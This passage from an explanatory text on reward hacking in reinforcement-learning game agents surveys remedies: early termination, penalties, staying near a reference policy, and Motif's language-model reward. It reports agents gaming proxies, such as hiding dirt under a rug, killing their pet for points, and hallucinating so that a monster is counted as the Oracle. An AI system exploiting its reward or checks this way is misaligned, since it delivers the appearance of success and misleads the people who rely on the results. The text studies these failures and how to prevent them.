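The designer can limit farming by ending an episode when the agent goes too long without progress. This requires a definition of progress, and an agent may learn to do the least that satisfies it. Suppose an episode in the toy dungeon ends when the agent goes 50 steps without getting closer to the door than it has been before. The agent can kill nine slimes, take one step toward the door, then go back and kill more. It can reset the step count 19 times this way, and by then discounting has made reaching the door almost worthless.

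The limit must also fall within the agent's planning horizon. In the Pokémon Red study, the step budget ran out far beyond that horizon, which may be why it didn't stop the Bulbasaur agents from healing repeatedly.

Besides stopping farming, ending episodes early can protect the credit for good actions. Dharna and colleagues explain that researchers who teach simulated humanoids to walk usually end a trial when the body drops below a certain height, because penalties for thrashing on the ground would otherwise count against the good steps before the fall. But the rule also keeps the agent from finding other solutions. When Batra and colleagues removed it, the humanoid learned to slide along on its hips with its feet hardly touching the ground. In a role-playing game, a strict limit could similarly cut off a character that was building up strength for a hard fight. Human playthroughs can help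 set the limit by showing how long good players go without visible progress.

### Penalising named behaviour

A designer who knows the exploit can add a penalty for it to the reward. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, a paper from October 2026, tests this on a five-by-five grid with four pieces of dirt and a bin. The agent has 40 steps and can either carry dirt to the bin, one piece at a time, or hide it under a rug. The proxy reward counts squares that don't look dirty, while the true reward counts pieces delivered to the bin.

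The agent receives a penalty of 1 each time it covers dirt, and another 1 if it is still holding dirt when the episode ends. Training doubles both penalties. Covering a piece of dirt therefore raises the proxy by 1 but brings a penalty of 2, for a net loss of 1.

In this grid, the cost measures the gap between the proxy and the goal exactly. Each piece of dirt that the agent deals with ends up in the bin, under a rug or in its hands. All three raise the proxy by 1, but only the first raises the true reward, so

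gain in proxy reward = true reward + cost

If a designer could cap the cost at 1, the true reward would be at most 1 below the proxy gain. The experiment used the ordinary penalty, which discourages the behaviour but sets no firm limit.

Both agents finished with a proxy reward of 23. The agent without the penalty covered two pieces of dirt and delivered none, for a true reward of 0. The agent with the penalty covered none and delivered two, for a true reward of 2 out of a possible 4. That agent was holding a third piece when time ran out, so it still showed one of the two penalised behaviours.

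The penalty may not explain all of the improvement. The penalised agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations in the agent's memory, and its performance fell back toward that of the unpenalised agent, so the demonstrations seem to have been essential. The paper's figures for the unpenalised agent are also slightly inconsistent. The grid starts with 20 clean-looking squares, so a final count of 23 is a gain of 3, but the paper reports a gain of 2.

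One final test of each agent on one fixed layout can show that the method is possible, but not how well it would work in a large game. The exact accounting also depends on knowing everything that can happen to a piece of dirt, and nobody could list everything a NetHack hero might do for points. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) point out in *Correlated Proxies* that constraints shift the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing the constraints and their weights. For example, if a designer penalises killing slimes, the agent may switch to killing bats.

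### Keeping the agent close to a reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues propose a restraint that doesn't require a list of exploits. It starts from a reference policy, an existing way of behaving that the designer finds acceptable. In a talk on the work, *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw (2025) describes this policy as the behaviour a designer may have had in mind when writing the reward. For a game, it could be a policy trained to imitate recorded human play.

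Their definition of reward hacking has two conditions. First, the proxy and the true reward must be positively correlated over the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy, which excludes rewards that were never related to the goal. Second, an agent trained on the proxy must end up with less true reward than the reference policy. Nearly every XP reward is hackable under the definition by Skalse and colleagues, but this definition applies only if optimising the reward makes the results worse than they were under the reference policy.

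The correlation usually breaks down because training takes the agent into situations that were rare under the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise the agent for spending its time differently. They prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √(1 − r²) × √χ²]

Here r is the correlation, and each gain is measured from the reference policy, in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the agent's use of time differs from the reference policy's. Training maximises the part in brackets. If that part is positive, the true reward must have risen, even if nobody can measure it. The factor before √χ² is 0.44 when the correlation is 0.9 and 0.87 when it is 0.5, so a less reliable proxy needs a stronger penalty.

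For example, suppose the reference policy spends 1% of its time fighting weak monsters. If the agent spends 2% of its time on these fights, √χ² is about 0.1. If it spends half its time on them, √χ² is about 4.9. The penalty is therefore small for small changes in how the agent plays and large for farming. If the agent does something the reference policy never does, the penalty is infinite.

A more common penalty compares the actions that the agent's policy and the reference policy would choose in the same situation. Laidlaw and colleagues show that small differences in actions can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Comparing how often each policy reaches each situation detects this divergence. Because these frequencies are hard to calculate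 directly, the researchers train a second neural network to tell the agent's behaviour from the reference policy's and base the penalty on its output.

They tested the method on a chatbot and four other simulated tasks. These are the median true rewards from five runs of each of the four, where higher is better:

| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Watering tomatoes |
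|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy with the best penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Proxy with the best penalty on time spent | −1.15 | −10.24 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The penalty on time spent prevented the collapse in all four tasks. In traffic and glucose control, it closed about 85% of the gap between the reference policy and an agent trained on the true reward. In the pandemic task, it closed only 21%, which reflects a limitation of the method. If the reference policy is mediocre and good play looks very different, the penalty can keep the agent mediocre.

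The table also somewhat overstates how well the penalty works, because Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the best penalty strength. A designer who can't measure the true reward would have to guess the strength, although in most games a count of wins or bosses beaten would be a good enough measure. Medians can also hide failures. One version of the penalty had a respectable median of −1.34 in traffic but a standard deviation of 22.6, so at least one of its five runs must have performed very badly.

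None of these tasks is an XP game, and XP doesn't fit the definition of a proxy well, because the definition compares the two rewards step by step. In the toy dungeon, the agent gets XP when a slime dies and the true reward when it reaches the door, never on the same step. Any reference policy that sometimes does both therefore produces a slightly negative correlation, so XP doesn't qualify as a proxy. The theorem could apply if the designer measured the goal by something that accumulates during play, such as progress along the route. Otherwise, the penalty may still help, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

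A mediocre reference policy doesn't always prevent an agent from improving. Wołczyk and colleagues, for example, trained a NetHack agent with a penalty that kept it close to a reference network, and the agent still visited more dungeon levels than that network did.

### Learning a reward from a language model's preferences

A designer can replace the XP reward with a learned judgement of good play. Motif gets this judgement from a language model. NetHack displays short messages, such as reports that a door has opened or a monster has died, on 10% to 20% of its screens. Klissarov and colleagues used these messages as captions for what was happening in the game.

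They collected about 10 million observations from agents trained on the game's score and formed 500,000 pairs. For each pair, they gave the two captions to Llama 2, a language model from Meta, and asked which, if either, was the better sign of progress. In one example, it chose a message about a staircase and a helmet over one about solid stone. Its explanation was that the staircase might lead deeper into the dungeon, although the message described a staircase going up.

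A smaller neural network then learned to give each caption a reward that fitted these choices. If two captions have rewards a and b, the network's predicted chance that the language model prefers the first is

eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

A difference of 1 between the rewards corresponds to a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 to 88%. Klissarov and colleagues set the lower half of the rewards to zero to reduce noise, then divided the rest by N³. The language model isn't used in the agent's training after that, so it doesn't have to evaluate every step.

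Agents trained only on Motif's reward reached a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself, and agents trained on both did better still. The score-trained agents hurried down the dungeon before they were strong enough, while Motif's agents killed more monsters, reached higher experience levels and lived longer. The score-trained agents also killed their own pet in 99.4% of games, because this earns points and stops the pet from taking later kills. Agents trained on Motif's reward killed their pet in 33.4% of games, although this figure varied widely between runs.

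The learned reward still depends on what the designer asks for. The standard prompt instructed the language model to prefer agents that raise the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going downstairs. Agents did well without these hints, but less well than with them. Asking for agents that go down the dungeon produced 17% more descents than the prompt without hints, and asking for combat produced 150% more kills.

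Many of the preferred messages, such as the one about an opening door, describe steps toward something useful. Motif therefore rewards intermediate steps as well as goals, as the learned reward in Montezuma's Revenge did when its agent stayed on the ladder. Dividing by N³ makes this less risky, because opening the same door repeatedly soon earns almost nothing.

### How two reasonable rewards produced an exploit

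Klissarov and colleagues also tried a task in which the agent gets a reward of 50 for finding the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. Agents trained on this reward alone made no meaningful progress. With Motif's reward added, the agent succeeded in about 30% of games (Dharna and colleagues report 40%), though it almost never left the first level.

The agent had learned to wait, sometimes for thousands of turns, until it met a yellow mold. It killed the mold and ate the corpse, which made its character hallucinate and see monsters in changing, random forms. The agent then stood near another monster without attacking and tried to survive until the monster looked like the Oracle. The software recorded a success because it checked only which character appeared on the screen.

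Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, meaning that two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour alone lead to an exploit when combined. With Motif's reward, the agent learned to survive and kill monsters but had no particular reason to look for the Oracle. The Oracle reward provided that reason, but an agent trained on it alone never became capable enough to collect it. An agent trained on both could carry out the trick and was rewarded for it.

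The Oracle reward, however, was already faulty because it counted a hallucinated Oracle. Nobody noticed until a more capable agent exploited the fault, because earlier agents were too weak to find it. Adding a reward that makes an agent more capable is therefore a good reason to check the other rewards again.

Two changes removed the exploit. After the researchers reworded the prompt, keeping nearly the same meaning, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real Oracle. This fix is unreliable because nobody could have predicted its effect from the wording. The researchers also changed the task so that success didn't count while the character was hallucinating. The agent could still solve this version, but less often.

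### What the designer must know beforehand

The remedies require different kinds of knowledge:

| Remedy | What the designer must know |
|---|---|
| Cap the total | Roughly how much XP a character needs |
| Pay each source once | Which events count as the same source |
| Fade out the XP reward | When the agent can reach the goal without it |
| End the episode | What progress looks like, and how long good play can go without it |
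| Penalise named behaviour | The exploit |
| Stay close to a reference policy | An example of acceptable play, and how far to let the agent depart from it |
| Learn a reward from a language model | How to describe good play, and whether the model understands the game |

Only a penalty for a specific behaviour requires the designer to know the exploit. The other methods require knowledge of the game or of good play, which a designer is more likely to have before training. For ordinary farming, a cap or one-time reward is usually the sensible first choice, because it requires the least knowledge and its effect is easy to calculate.

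Most of these remedies would not have stopped the hallucinating agent. Capping the Oracle reward or giving it only once would have changed nothing, because the agent needed to collect it only once. Fading out Motif's reward would have left the faulty Oracle reward in place. Ending the episode after a long stay on one level might have stopped the agent, but it would also have stopped heroes who were building up strength. A penalty for straying from human play might also have worked, since people rarely search for yellow molds in order to hallucinate. The right fix was to check for hallucination, which Klissarov and colleagues knew to add only after looking at how the agent was succeeding.
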